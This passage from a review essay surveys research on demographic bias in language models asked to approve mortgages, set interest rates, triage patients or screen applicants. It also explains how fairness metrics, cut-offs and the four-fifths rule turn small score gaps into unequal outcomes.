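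Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 both tests in a single prompt to see whether its word score predicted its decisions. A one-point rise in the word score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.68, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 73%. One point is a large step, however, because it is the difference between no association and a perfect one.

This is weaker evidence about lending than it looks. The researchers acknowledge that the decisions mirror the word lists, and a model that has just written "Julia" after "wedding" may simply be staying consistent with that choice when it makes a decision a few lines later. When they asked GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about one person at a time, it was less biased, agreeing 91% of the time that a female student should study science. It still accepted unfavourable assignments more readily for members of marginalised groups than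 for others (0.85 against 0.59 on the paper's yes-to-no measure). Lenders usually decide applications one at a time, but a clinic that ranks patients for a few places is closer to the paired test.

### Inside a mortgage decision

Bai and colleagues mostly had access only to the models' answers. Tripathy and Buckmann examined Gemma-3-12B's hidden states as it decided 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, which came from one of two lists of 15. The model had to answer with one letter for approval or another for denial.

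The model approved 27.27% of the white-named applications and 27.13% of the Black-named ones, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.83). Only 22 pairs received different answers, with the model approving only the white-named applicant in 12 and only the Black-named applicant in 10. The decision margin, meaning how strongly the model favoured one letter over the other, also showed no significant racial difference. Approvals rose with credit score, so the model was using information in the applications.

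They then compared the hidden states at the last position in the prompt, from which the model produces its decision. For each pair *i* and layer *l*, they subtracted the white-named state from the Black-named one and averaged the results over all *N* pairs:

μₗ = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ,Black − hᵢ,white)

The result is the mean difference vector. Because each pair differs only in the name, this vector captures how changing a white-associated name to a Black-associated one consistently shifts the hidden state. Its length grew from nearly zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies the racial signal but learns to keep it out of the decision.

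The difference grew, but it stayed small relative to the hidden states, which are long lists of numbers that can also get larger from layer to layer. It was about 1% of the size of an individual hidden state both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked.

Activation steering tests whether such a signal can affect the answer. The experimenter changes the hidden state while the model runs:

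new state = h + d × α × μ

Here *d* is +1 to push towards the Black-named average and −1 to push towards the white-named one, and α sets the strength of the push, up to 40. The researchers used 100 pairs of applications. The model had approved 32 of the white-named applications and 31 of the Black-named ones. Pushing the 32 approved white-named applications towards the Black-named average at full strength in layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all of them into denials. The same push in early or late layers had little effect.

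The reverse push, towards the white-named average, rarely turned denied Black-named applications into approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as a directional bias, but denied white-named applications also rarely became approvals when pushed towards the Black-named average. Denials may have been harder to overturn than approvals in either direction. A fairer comparison would push approved Black-named applications towards the white-named average and count the new denials. The researchers planned that test and report minimal effects, but their text describes the applications as denials, so the result is somewhat unclear.

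The difference was largest in the late layers, but steering there barely worked. The researchers took the vectors from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24 instead. The layer 46 vector turned every approval into a denial at a strength of only 10, so the late difference was not just noise. This does not show that the late signal is more potent, because the late vector is much longer than layer 24's own and so makes a much larger change at the same strength.

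Two other models approved the two groups at similar rates when given the same applications. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked best on Black-named applications and in later layers, the opposite of the pattern in Gemma. Steering gave no reliable result in Llama-3.1-8B, because the model's answers became incoherent at the layers where steering had any effect. The difference between Gemma and Qwen suggests that the vector does not represent a simple belief that Black applicants are bad risks, since such a belief would probably produce the same pattern in both models.

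### Does steering reveal a bias or create one?

Changing the name on an application already adds the difference at its natural strength, and the result was 12 pairs in one direction and 10 in the other. Steering multiplied the average difference by up to 40. Since that difference was about 1% of the size of a hidden state, the strongest push was about 40% of that size, far larger than any change a name produced in the test. The experiment therefore shows that a much stronger signal of this kind would affect Gemma's decisions, but not that the signal affects them in normal use. The approval rates suggest that it doesn't for these applications.

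Tripathy and Buckmann tested whether any change of name would have the same effect by using a placebo that paired white-associated names with each other and Black-associated names with each other. The resulting vectors were much shorter and flipped far fewer approvals, which counts against the idea that the model was reacting to names in general. But random differences within a group tend to cancel when averaged, so these vectors would be expected to be shorter, and a shorter vector shifts the model less at the same multiple. A vector of equal length pointing in an unrelated direction would be a stricter test. Like any test based on names, the placebo also can't separate race from social class or familiarity.

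The researchers looked for a racial feature directly, using sparse autoencoders, tools that break hidden states into thousands of separate features that people can often interpret. They searched four layers for features that responded differently to the two groups of names, after accounting for credit score and the rest of the file. The features they found had no recognisable connection with race. The signal may be spread over many features, the tool may have been too coarse, or the vector may be a mixture in which race itself is only one component.

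Tripathy and Buckmann also brought a gap back without steering. An automated search found reworded instructions that lowered approvals for Black-named applicants without mentioning race, although the gap was small in one of the four runs. Lightly retraining a tiny part of the model did the same. The retraining result proves little about existing bias, since one could probably train a model to reject any group of names it can tell apart. The rewording result is more worrying because lenders write their own instructions, but most lenders don't search for wording that creates a gap, as the program did here.

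The researchers attribute the equal approvals to instruction tuning. They could not confirm this by comparing the model with the untuned version of Gemma, which approved every application, even the riskiest.

Decisions made without altering the model's hidden states give a better reason to distrust equal approval rates. Llama-3.1-8B treated the two sets of names alike here, but in Agarwal and colleagues' mortgage audit it refused otherwise identical files far more often when they contained figures for a majority-Hispanic district.

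### Sex and race in a clinical model

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) investigated where a model represents a patient's sex and race. They applied activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity with activity from a different prompt, to OLMo-7B-Instruct. When asked for an example of a patient with multiple sclerosis, OLMo strongly tended to generate a female patient. The researchers took the model's activity from the sentence "The patient is Male" and inserted it where the model processed the name of the disease.

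Patching a single middle layer, layer 18, was enough to control the patient's sex. The patch had little effect at its natural strength, but at double strength or more every invented patient was a man, and the rest of the description barely changed. Patching in activity from the words "prostate cancer" also worked, even in sentences about nurses and secretaries. Race was harder to locate because it involved both early and middle layers, and patching several neighbouring layers at once gave better results. This difficulty fits the failed search for a racial feature in Gemma.

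They then patched sex or race into 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety and asked OLMo whether each patient was at risk of depression. For the sex test, they first removed gendered words from the summaries. Averaged over four prompts, OLMo flagged patients 3.5 percentage points more often when patched as female than as male, and 8.25 points more often when patched as Black than as white. The race difference varied widely between prompts.

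The researchers also ran the ordinary version of this test, with the patient's group written in the prompt, and found gaps of 3.6 points for sex and 4.3 for race. Patching had an effect in the same direction as the written label in both cases. The effect was almost the same size for sex but roughly twice as large for race. The steering experiment on Gemma needs the same comparison, and there the ordinary gap was close to zero.

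It is unclear whether the difference is unfair. Ahsan and colleagues cite evidence that doctors diagnose depression more often in women and in Black adults, so a model that has learned this may be repeating a real difference in illness, a bias in diagnosis, or both. In a second task, patching the patient's sex or race slightly changed how high the model ranked the correct diagnosis. That test used only one case for each comparison, and all the results come from one small model.

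### Do stereotype scores predict unfair decisions?

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), by Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, compared bias scores for word embeddings with the fairness of systems built on them. Word embeddings represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. A standard test measures stereotypes in them by checking, for example, whether women's names lie closer to words about family than to words about careers. The researchers found positive correlations between the scores and the systems' bias only in very restricted settings, and in many cases they found no correlation or a negative one.

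Later work traced part of the problem to mismatched tests. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that some stereotype measures closely tracked bias in classifying people's occupations, while others tracked it much less closely. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation disappeared when the researchers measured the stereotype on sentences other than those used in the task. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reanalysed the original comparison using the same words for the stereotype measure and the task, and found moderate to high correlations for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but little or no correlation for detecting hate speech.

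Sivakumar and colleagues matched the tests more closely, using the same sentences and the same measure for a model's raw word predictions and for its answers to a prompt. They found correlations of at least 0.94 for gender, which is to be expected because the two tests are almost the same. The correlations also show only which occupations a model stereotypes, not how strongly. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22% to about 10% when the researchers phrased the task as a question. With that phrasing, bias was about 17% in ambiguous sentences and under 3% where the grammar made clear who was meant. Learned associations should therefore matter most in ambiguous cases, and a patient's vague first message to a chatbot is more likely to be ambiguous than a complete loan file.

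The most direct recent test supports this. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest membership of the elite. For each surname, the models first divided 100 points between high-status and lower-status schools and universities. They then scored invented candidates with identical qualifications but different names for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The table compares elite surnames with common ones.

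| Model | Extra points for high status | Effect on decision score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | +0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | +0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | +0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −0.034 |

The largest effect on decisions was small, and it appeared in Llama 4 Maverick, which had one of the weakest associations. For five of the models, the data rule out an effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. The models did not give the same status points to rare surnames without elite connotations, so they were not just reacting to unusual names.

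The correlation between association and decision was 0.20, but eight models are too few to estimate it well, and nearly all the effects were close to zero, which left little to predict. None of the decisions concerned loans or treatment, and the profiles gave the models clear evidence to score. Removing the explicit weights for that evidence produced no effect that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Abdullah X had planned to repeat the test in English and check whether answers were stable from run to run, but the project exceeded its budget limit for those checks.

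*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) covers lending and emergency triage as well as hiring. Five current models rated, accepted or ranked applications that differed in the applicant's name, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rankings matter because Bai and colleagues' results suggest that side-by-side comparison should bring out more bias. The hiring data were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty of the size reported in an earlier study, but the lending and triage data were not. Names are also a weak cue, as the researchers acknowledge, and Hofmann and colleagues found that dialect shifted simulated verdicts.

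*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a learned association causes unequal decisions by changing the association and measuring the decisions again. The researchers asked three small open-weight models questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. The models gave the stereotyped answers 71% to 81% of the probability before retraining to even out the answers, and 45% to 53% after. The researchers then trained both versions of each model to make predictions from three sets of records about real people, and compared the results for men and women.

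The retrained models did better on 23 of 27 measures of fairness, though often only slightly. One measure was the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive the favourable decision. When Llama-3.1 predicted who earns more than $50,000, its gap went from 30.8 to 30.3 percentage points, even though its stereotype score had fallen by about 90%. The records for this task contain a large difference between men's and women's earnings, and a model trained on them will learn that difference whatever it previously associated with women.

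German Credit, the only one of the three data sets about loans, had the least consistent results. The gap fell from 13.8 to 7.0 points for Phi-3 and from 10.7 to 7.8 for Gemma-2, but rose from 5.0 to 11.8 for Llama-3.1, even though Llama-3.1 had passed the stereotype test almost perfectly. The data set is small, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

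## How small score differences become unequal shares

A score harms people only when a cut-off or a limited number of places turns it into a decision. Many of the tests described so far measured how much a cue changes a score, but the number of people harmed also depends on where the cut-off is and how many people score close to it. The same difference in scores can reduce a group's approvals by nearly a third at one cut-off and by about 4% at another.

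### Measuring a gap

Two common measures look only at who receives the favourable decision. For groups A and B, they are:

demographic parity gap = (share of A selected) − (share of B selected)

equal opportunity gap = (share of A's qualified members selected) − (share of B's qualified members selected)

Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a loan, half of each group would repay it, and the lender approves 50 from each. If all 50 approved applicants from A would repay but only 35 of those from B would, the parity gap is zero. The equal opportunity gap is 30 percentage points, because the lender turned away 15 applicants from B who would have repaid and none from A.

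The equal opportunity gap is probably closer to what most people mean by unfairness, but an auditor can't measure it without knowing who was qualified. A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a hospital's records of who needed treatment may reflect past bias. Counterfactual audits largely avoid this problem because both versions of a file describe equally qualified people.

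Two other measures use the scores and ignore the decisions:

average score gap = (mean score of A) − (mean score of B)

rank-biserial correlation = (share of pairs in which A's member scores higher) − (share of pairs in which B's member scores higher)

The pairs are all possible combinations of one person from A and one from B. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the model ranks A's member higher as often as B's. An auditor can calculate both measures without knowing how the lender will use the scores. That makes them convenient, but also means they can miss what happens at the cut-off.

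### The same difference at several cut-offs

Suppose a model's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The mean is 0 for group A and −0.2 for group B. The average score gap is 0.2 and the rank-biserial correlation is about 0.11, however the lender uses the scores.

| Cut-off | A approved | B approved | Parity gap (points) | B's approval rate ÷ A's | B's refusal rate ÷ A's |
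|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 (strict) | 10.0% | 6.9% | 3.1 | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| −0.10 (middling) | 54.0% | 46.0% | 8.0 | 0.85 | 1.17 |
| −1.28 (lenient) | 90.0% | 86.0% | 4.0 | 0.96 | 1.40 |

With the strict cut-off, a member of B is only 0.69 times as likely to get a loan as a member of A. The number of people falls quickly in the upper tail of a bell curve, so a small downward shift in scores removes a large fraction of those above the cut-off. At a cut-off that only 1% of A can pass, the ratio drops to 0.58.

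The ratio doesn't show how many people are affected, though. B loses 8 approvals per 100 applicants under the middle cut-off, compared with about 3 under the strict one and about 4 under the lenient one, because more people score near the middle. The lenient lender also looks much worse if one counts refusals, since it turns down 14% of B and 10% of A.

A gap of 0.2 standard deviations is plausible. Kondapally and colleagues found gaps about three times as large between two dialects when models rated how articulate tweets were. The largest effect of an elite Chilean surname on a decision score was smaller, at 0.095 standard deviations. A penalty of that size would lower a 10.0% approval rate to about 8.5%.

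Groups with the same average score can also have different approval rates. Suppose both groups have a mean of 0, but B's standard deviation is 0.8, so its scores lie closer together. This might happen if a model extracted less information from one group's files and gave them middling scores. At the strict cut-off, 5.5% of B pass, against 10.0% of A. At the lenient cut-off, B does better, with 94.5% approved against 90.0%. The average score gap is zero, and so is the rank-biserial correlation, because A's member scores higher in half the pairs. Neither measure would reveal the differences in approval rates to the lender.

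### The four-fifths rule

Audits often compare ratios like these with 0.8, a threshold from US employment guidelines issued by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other federal agencies (EEOC, 1978). Enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. By this rule, the strict cut-off would suggest adverse impact and the lenient one would not, although the model and its scores are the same.

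The four-fifths rule has always allowed exceptions. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. With 100 applicants in each group, the strict cut-off would approve about ten people from A and seven from B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise computer scientists for turning this rule of thumb into a "disparate impact" metric and building it into fairness software. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the rule, and even a significant difference can be lawful if the employer shows that the practice is a business necessity.

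Watkins and colleagues also point out that the ratio changes when it is calculated from refusals instead of approvals. This matters a lot for mortgages, where most applicants succeed. In the CFPB's 2023 figures, 83.4% of Black applicants and 94.2% of non-Hispanic white applicants were not refused. The ratio of these shares is 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths test, although Black applicants were refused almost three times as often.

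The four-fifths rule is not a standard for lending or medicine. Watkins and colleagues note that only regulators use it, out of court and in employment cases. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the federal credit rule, Regulation B, dropped disparate impact from 21 July 2026. Many mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026).

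The rule may not last much longer in employment either. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the commission planned to rescind the guidelines and projected final action for November. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The Justice Department has advised the commission that the guidelines are unconstitutional. Rescinding them would not change the employment statute or its disparate-impact provisions. An audit can still use 0.8 as a rough signal, but passing it gives a lender no legal protection, and the result is a poor measure of how many people lost a loan.

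### Which measures predict selection

Cyberey and colleagues tested whether common measures of bias in scores predict who is selected. They used ten open-weight models, with 1.1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to screen résumés and grade essays.

For the screening task, Cyberey and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write six résumés of varying quality for each of four jobs, from retail worker to software engineer. They added names common among women and men in four racial groups and asked each model whether the candidate was a good fit. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". They then simulated 1,800 rounds of selection, with between one and five places to fill. In each round, they drew eight candidates, one for each combination of gender and race, and gave the places to the highest scorers.

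The essays were real, written in English by native speakers and by students from ten Asian countries and territories. Each model rated every essay from 1 to 5. An essay's score was the average of the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. The simulation again selected the highest scorers.

The table shows how closely each measure correlated with the gaps in selection, relative to white men for résumés and native speakers for essays. It includes the average score gap, the rank-biserial correlation, and two measures of how much the groups' whole score distributions differ (Jensen–Shannon divergence and earth mover's distance). An asterisk marks correlations that were not significant at the 1% level.

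| Measure | Résumés: parity gap | Résumés: equal opportunity gap | Essays: parity gap | Essays: equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13* | −0.02* | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19* |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09* | −0.06* | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

In résumé screening, the average score gap was a very weak predictor of the parity gap, with a correlation between 0.13 and 0.19 for every quota. The rank-biserial correlation predicted the parity gap well on both tasks.

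The likely reason is the shape of the distributions. Essay scores were fairly symmetrical, but résumé scores were heavily skewed, with a long tail of low values and some extreme outliers. A few very low scores can pull a group's average down far without affecting who ranks highest. Suppose four candidates from group A score 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.13, and four from group B score 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.16. Both groups average 0.775, so the average score gap is zero. But if the top three scorers are selected, all three come from A. The rank-biserial correlation is 0.5, because the candidate from A scores higher in 12 of the 16 possible A–B pairs and lower in 4.

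An inaccurate fairness measure could lead a company to buy a more biased model. When Cyberey and colleagues ranked the ten models by fairness in résumé screening, the usual measures often rated models with larger selection gaps as fairer than models with smaller ones. The errors also differed between groups. When Gemma 7B screened applicants for the financial analyst job, every measure except the rank-biserial correlation understated the disadvantage to white women.

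The success of the rank-biserial correlation is partly to be expected, because it measures the order of the candidates and the simulation selected candidates by their order. It would be less reliable for a lender with a fixed cut-off and groups whose scores have different spreads. In the invented case, for example, the correlation is zero but B gets barely half as many approvals as A. When the cut-off or quota is known, applying it to the scores and counting who is selected is safer.

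All ten models are now old, and neither task concerns credit or medicine, so the exact correlations probably won't carry over to current models deciding loans. But the same arithmetic will apply, because small differences in score can produce large gaps in selection for any model whose scores bunch together near the cut-off.

### Approval thresholds

A lender's threshold can be built into how a language model answers. If the model must answer "approve" or "deny" and always gives the more probable word, the threshold is 50%. An applicant whose name lowers the probability of "approve" from 90% to 80% still gets the loan, but one whose name lowers it from 52% to 48% is refused. A name can therefore affect many scores but change few decisions if few applicants are near the threshold.

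If the software instead picks the word at random according to the probabilities, any drop in the probability of approval raises the risk of refusal. An applicant whose probability falls from 90% to 80% is twice as likely to be refused. Over many applications, the approval rate equals the average probability, so the average score gap equals the demographic parity gap. Two lenders using the same model and prompt could therefore refuse different people because they chose different settings for how the model picks words.

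Lenders also move their thresholds. When a bank tightens its standards in a recession, the disparity between groups may grow or shrink even if the model stays the same, so an audit done at last year's cut-off may no longer apply. In the bell-curve example, tightening from the lenient cut-off to the middle one doubles the parity gap, and tightening further shrinks it again. The concentration of borderline cases may also help explain why some audits find larger gaps among riskier loans. A lender would learn more from approval and refusal rates at several plausible cut-offs than from a single average.

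Approval gaps can persist even when no input is an obvious stand-in for race. Relman Colfax (2024), a law firm, monitored the credit model of the online lender Upstart under an agreement with two advocacy groups. It found no quantitative evidence that the model's variables acted as close proxies for protected groups, but it found approval disparities for Black applicants. It also identified an alternative model that it believed would probably have been viable and would have caused smaller disparities. Upstart's system is not a language model, but a lender using one could likewise find no close proxies among its inputs and still have unequal approvals.

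### Scarce beds and appointments

A lender can usually approve one more good applicant, but in a hospital with a fixed number of beds, a higher score for one patient may mean another is not admitted. The cut-off is the score of the last patient admitted, so it changes with the number of beds and the other patients in the queue.

Suppose 500 patients from each group need a bed equally badly, but a model scores them as in the bell-curve example, with B's mean 0.2 lower. If there are 100 beds, about 59 go to A and 41 to B. With 500 beds, the split is about 270 to 230, so the gap grows from 18 beds to 40. With 900 beds, about 59 of the 100 patients turned away are from B. Adding beds helps both groups but doesn't reliably narrow the gap between them until there are almost enough for everyone. Correcting the scores when there are only 100 beds would give B about nine more, which would otherwise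 have gone to patients from A.

Ranking people also requires a more precise score than sorting them into pass and fail. A model that can tell very sick patients from mildly ill ones may still be bad at ranking fifty very sick patients, and a hospital with ten beds needs that ranking to decide who gets one. Under the EEOC guidelines, evidence that justifies using an employment test as pass or fail may likewise not justify ranking people by it.

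Coarse scores make this worse. If a model rates urgency from 1 to 5 and thirty patients get a 5, the hospital needs another rule to decide who gets the ten beds. It might admit whoever arrived first, which favours people who live nearby or can leave work easily. Asking the model to rank the thirty would break the ties, but comparing patients side by side may bring out biases that separate ratings don't show.

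## Loan approvals, interest rates and reasons for denial

A mortgage lender could ask a language model whether to approve a loan, what interest rate to charge, or what reasons to give for a refusal. Bias may appear in only one of these answers. For example, a model may approve two groups equally often but suggest higher interest rates for one, or give one vaguer reasons for refusal. The evidence on all three kinds of answer comes from simulated decisions, though the two largest audits used real applications.

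### Stating the applicant's race

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, to evaluate 1,000 mortgage applications from the 2022 HMDA data. Public HMDA data omit credit scores, so the researchers made three versions of each application, with invented scores of 640 (fair), 715 (about the national average) and 790 (very good). They submitted each version twice, once with the applicant labelled Black and once labelled white, which made 6,000 files. For each file, the model had to approve or refuse the loan and choose an interest rate between 3% and 10%, in half-point steps.

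The researchers then fitted this equation to the answers:

answer = a × (credit score) + b × (1 if Black, 0 if white) + (a constant for each loan) + error

The constant accounts for everything that stays the same across the six versions of a loan, such as the applicant's income and debts and the value of the house. *b* therefore measures the effect of changing the race label.

The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants. The approval rates were about 87% and 96%, so the model refused Black applicants about three times as often. It also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants.

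Raising an applicant's credit score by 61 points, one standard deviation, increased approvals by 4.3 percentage points. The label "Black" reduced approvals about as much as a 120-point drop in credit score, and it raised interest rates about as much as a 30-point drop.

The gaps were wider for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, one standard deviation below the average, the approval gap was 13.3 points and the interest gap 47 basis points. On an average loan of $334,000, that interest gap would cost the borrower about $35,700 over 30 years. High debts relative to income or a large loan relative to the value of the house also widened the gaps.

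Part of this pattern probably comes from the approval threshold. GPT-4 Turbo approved nearly all strong applications, which left few decisions for race to change. When Bowen and colleagues analysed approvals with a logistic regression, the label "Black" cut the odds of approval by about 70%, and the extra penalty for riskier applications mostly disappeared. But interest rates have no such threshold, and the gap in rates also widened, so the model does seem to have penalised risky Black applicants more heavily.

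When the researchers repeated the main April 2024 test in July, they found that the gaps had grown to 13.5 points and 44 basis points. They had requested the same version of the model and set it to vary its answers as little as possible, so the direction of the result is more dependable than its exact size.

### Names, cities and other groups

Lenders would not normally tell a model an applicant's race, so Bowen and colleagues replaced the racial label with names that more than 80% of people in a survey had perceived as Black or as white. The model approved applicants with Black names 1.3 percentage points less often than those with white names and gave them interest rates 10 basis points higher. These gaps are 15% and 29% as large as the ones found when the applicant's race was stated.

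In another version, the only cue to the applicant's race was their city. For each state, the researchers used the cities with the largest and smallest Black shares of the population, among those with more than 50,000 people. The model recommended rates 6 basis points higher in the city with the larger Black share, but approvals did not differ significantly. City is a weak cue in much of the country, and in twelve states the two cities' Black shares differ by less than five percentage points. The national average could therefore hide a larger effect in more segregated states.

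The researchers also compared four labels with a file that did not mention race or ethnicity:

| Label | Change in approvals (points) | Change in interest rate (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| White | +0.8 | −5 |
| Asian | −0.1 (not significant) | −6 |
| Hispanic | −1.2 | +12 |
| Black | −7.7 | +30 |

The model approved Hispanic applicants less often than white applicants and charged them higher interest rates, but these gaps were much smaller than those for Black applicants. It also approved 70-year-olds 1.6 points less often than 30-year-olds and charged them 17 basis points more. It showed no significant difference between men and women.

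### Eight models on the same applications

Bowen and colleagues gave the same files to seven other models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The table shows the gaps between Black and white applicants whose files were otherwise identical.

| Model | Overall approval rate | Approval gap (points) | Interest gap (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | −1.1 | +19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80% | −9.8 | +24 |
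| Llama 3 8B | 100% | none possible | +7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | −0.3 (not significant) | +24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 58% | −31.9 | +47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 86% | −8.3 | +37 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% | +0.3 (not significant) | +9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91% | −8.5 | +35 |

All eight models gave Black applicants higher interest rates. The gap in approval rates varied much more between models, partly because a model that approves everyone cannot have one. An auditor who looked only at approvals would have cleared Llama 3 70B, which added about a quarter of a percentage point to Black applicants' interest rates. Newer or larger models did not reliably do better. Anthropic's more capable Opus had a much wider approval gap than Sonnet, and GPT-4 Turbo did worse than the older GPT-4.

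Opus also often declined to decide when the applicant was Black. With up to ten attempts per file, it gave a usable answer for only 74% of Black applicants, compared with nearly 100% of white applicants. When allowed a longer reply, it often objected that race should not be a factor in lending. The objection is reasonable, but a lender using Opus would have had to handle about a quarter of its Black applicants' files another way, and almost none of its white applicants' files.

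On average across the models, a Black applicant would need a credit score about 52 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval, and about 22 points higher to get the same interest rate. The 52-point figure can mislead because it depends partly on how strongly a model's approvals respond to credit scores. Sonnet's approval gap was only 1.1 percentage points, but its approvals hardly changed with credit score, so the gap is equivalent to roughly 75 points of credit score. The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had an approval gap almost 30 times as large, equivalent to about 67 points of credit score.

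### Thin files and fuller ones

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested five open-weight models that a bank could run on its own computers. They generated 197 applicant profiles that statistically resembled real mortgage applications from 2019, and forced the models to answer with a number or yes or no. One prompt gave only the applicant's race and credit score. A second added income, loan amount, debts and loan-to-value ratio. A third replaced the race label in the second prompt with the applicant's university, which was either Howard, a historically Black university, or Brigham Young, where less than 1% of students identify as Black.

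The table shows how many more basis points the models charged the applicant labelled Black, or the Howard graduate. A negative number means they charged that applicant less.

| Model | Race and credit score only | Race in a fuller file | University in a fuller file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 12 |
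| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 12 |

Cook and Kazinnik compared these gaps with research on human lenders, which had found that minority borrowers paid 6.5 basis points more after adjustment for similar information. Four of the five models produced a larger gap when given the fuller file and the applicant's race.

The university results are harder to interpret because Brigham Young belongs to the Mormon church and 99% of its students are members. The comparison therefore varies religion at least as much as race. The researchers found that both names activated the part of the model's internal state associated with race, but this doesn't rule out an effect of religion.

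Some results favoured Black applicants. Given only race and a credit score, Command R charged them almost one percentage point less in interest. Mistral was more likely to approve Black applicants with poor credit than white ones, but it also charged them more interest.

Mistral's interest rates also depended on the race of the loan officer it was told to play. When it was given only the applicant's credit score and race, its rates for Black applicants were 31 basis points higher than for white applicants when it played a white officer, and 37 lower when it played a Black officer. With the fuller file, its rates were higher for Black applicants in both roles, by 14 basis points as a white officer and 7 as a Black officer.

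### The neighbourhood

Agarwal and colleagues tested 8,373 pairs of applications from California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. The two applications in each pair differed only in their neighbourhood figures, which described a minority district in one and a mostly white district in the other. The minority districts were at least half Black, at least half Hispanic or at least 30% Asian, which gives 15 combinations of state and group.

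The table shows how much more often each model refused the minority version. The last column leaves out two combinations with fewer than 60 pairs.

| Model | Average gap (points) | Significant gaps, out of 15 | Largest significant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 15 | 20.6 (Hispanic, New York) |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 13 | 13.1 (Hispanic, New York) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 11 | 6.2 (Black, New York) |
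| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 2 | 2.3 (Black, Illinois) |

Llama-Open-Finance, a version of Llama-3.1 with further training on finance, was only somewhat less biased than the original. Gaps tended to be smaller for Asian districts than for Black and Hispanic ones. Mistral treated the two versions of an application almost identically, so a model of this size can evidently do the task without reacting much to the neighbourhood.

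These gaps are far larger than the one Bowen and colleagues found when they changed the city. The prompts in this audit stated the district's minority percentage outright, and the models were much smaller than GPT-4 Turbo. The files also lacked a credit score, and many may have been borderline, since real lenders had refused them all. The audits differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

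### Reasons for denial

Applicants who are refused a loan need to know why so they can correct a mistake or improve their application before trying again. US mortgage lenders choose from nine denial reason codes: debt-to-income ratio, employment history, credit history, collateral, insufficient cash, unverifiable information, incomplete application, refusal of mortgage insurance, and "Other". Agarwal and colleagues told the models to pick only the codes that had meaningfully affected the decision. They then compared the codes given for two versions of the same application that differed only in neighbourhood, using only pairs where the model had refused both.

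The minority version of an application received more reasons for denial in most combinations of state and group. Even Mistral, which denied the two versions about equally often, gave an average of 3.47 reasons to applicants from Hispanic districts in New York and 2.56 when the same applicants appeared to come from white districts.

Each model had its own favourite reasons. The table gives some of the larger differences in how often a model cited a reason.

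| Reason | Model | Districts | Minority version | White version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | Llama-3.1-8B | Hispanic, New York | 39.7% | 25.4% |
| Credit history | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Black, Georgia | 52.6% | 45.9% |
| Insufficient cash | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Hispanic, New York | 35.3% | 18.0% |
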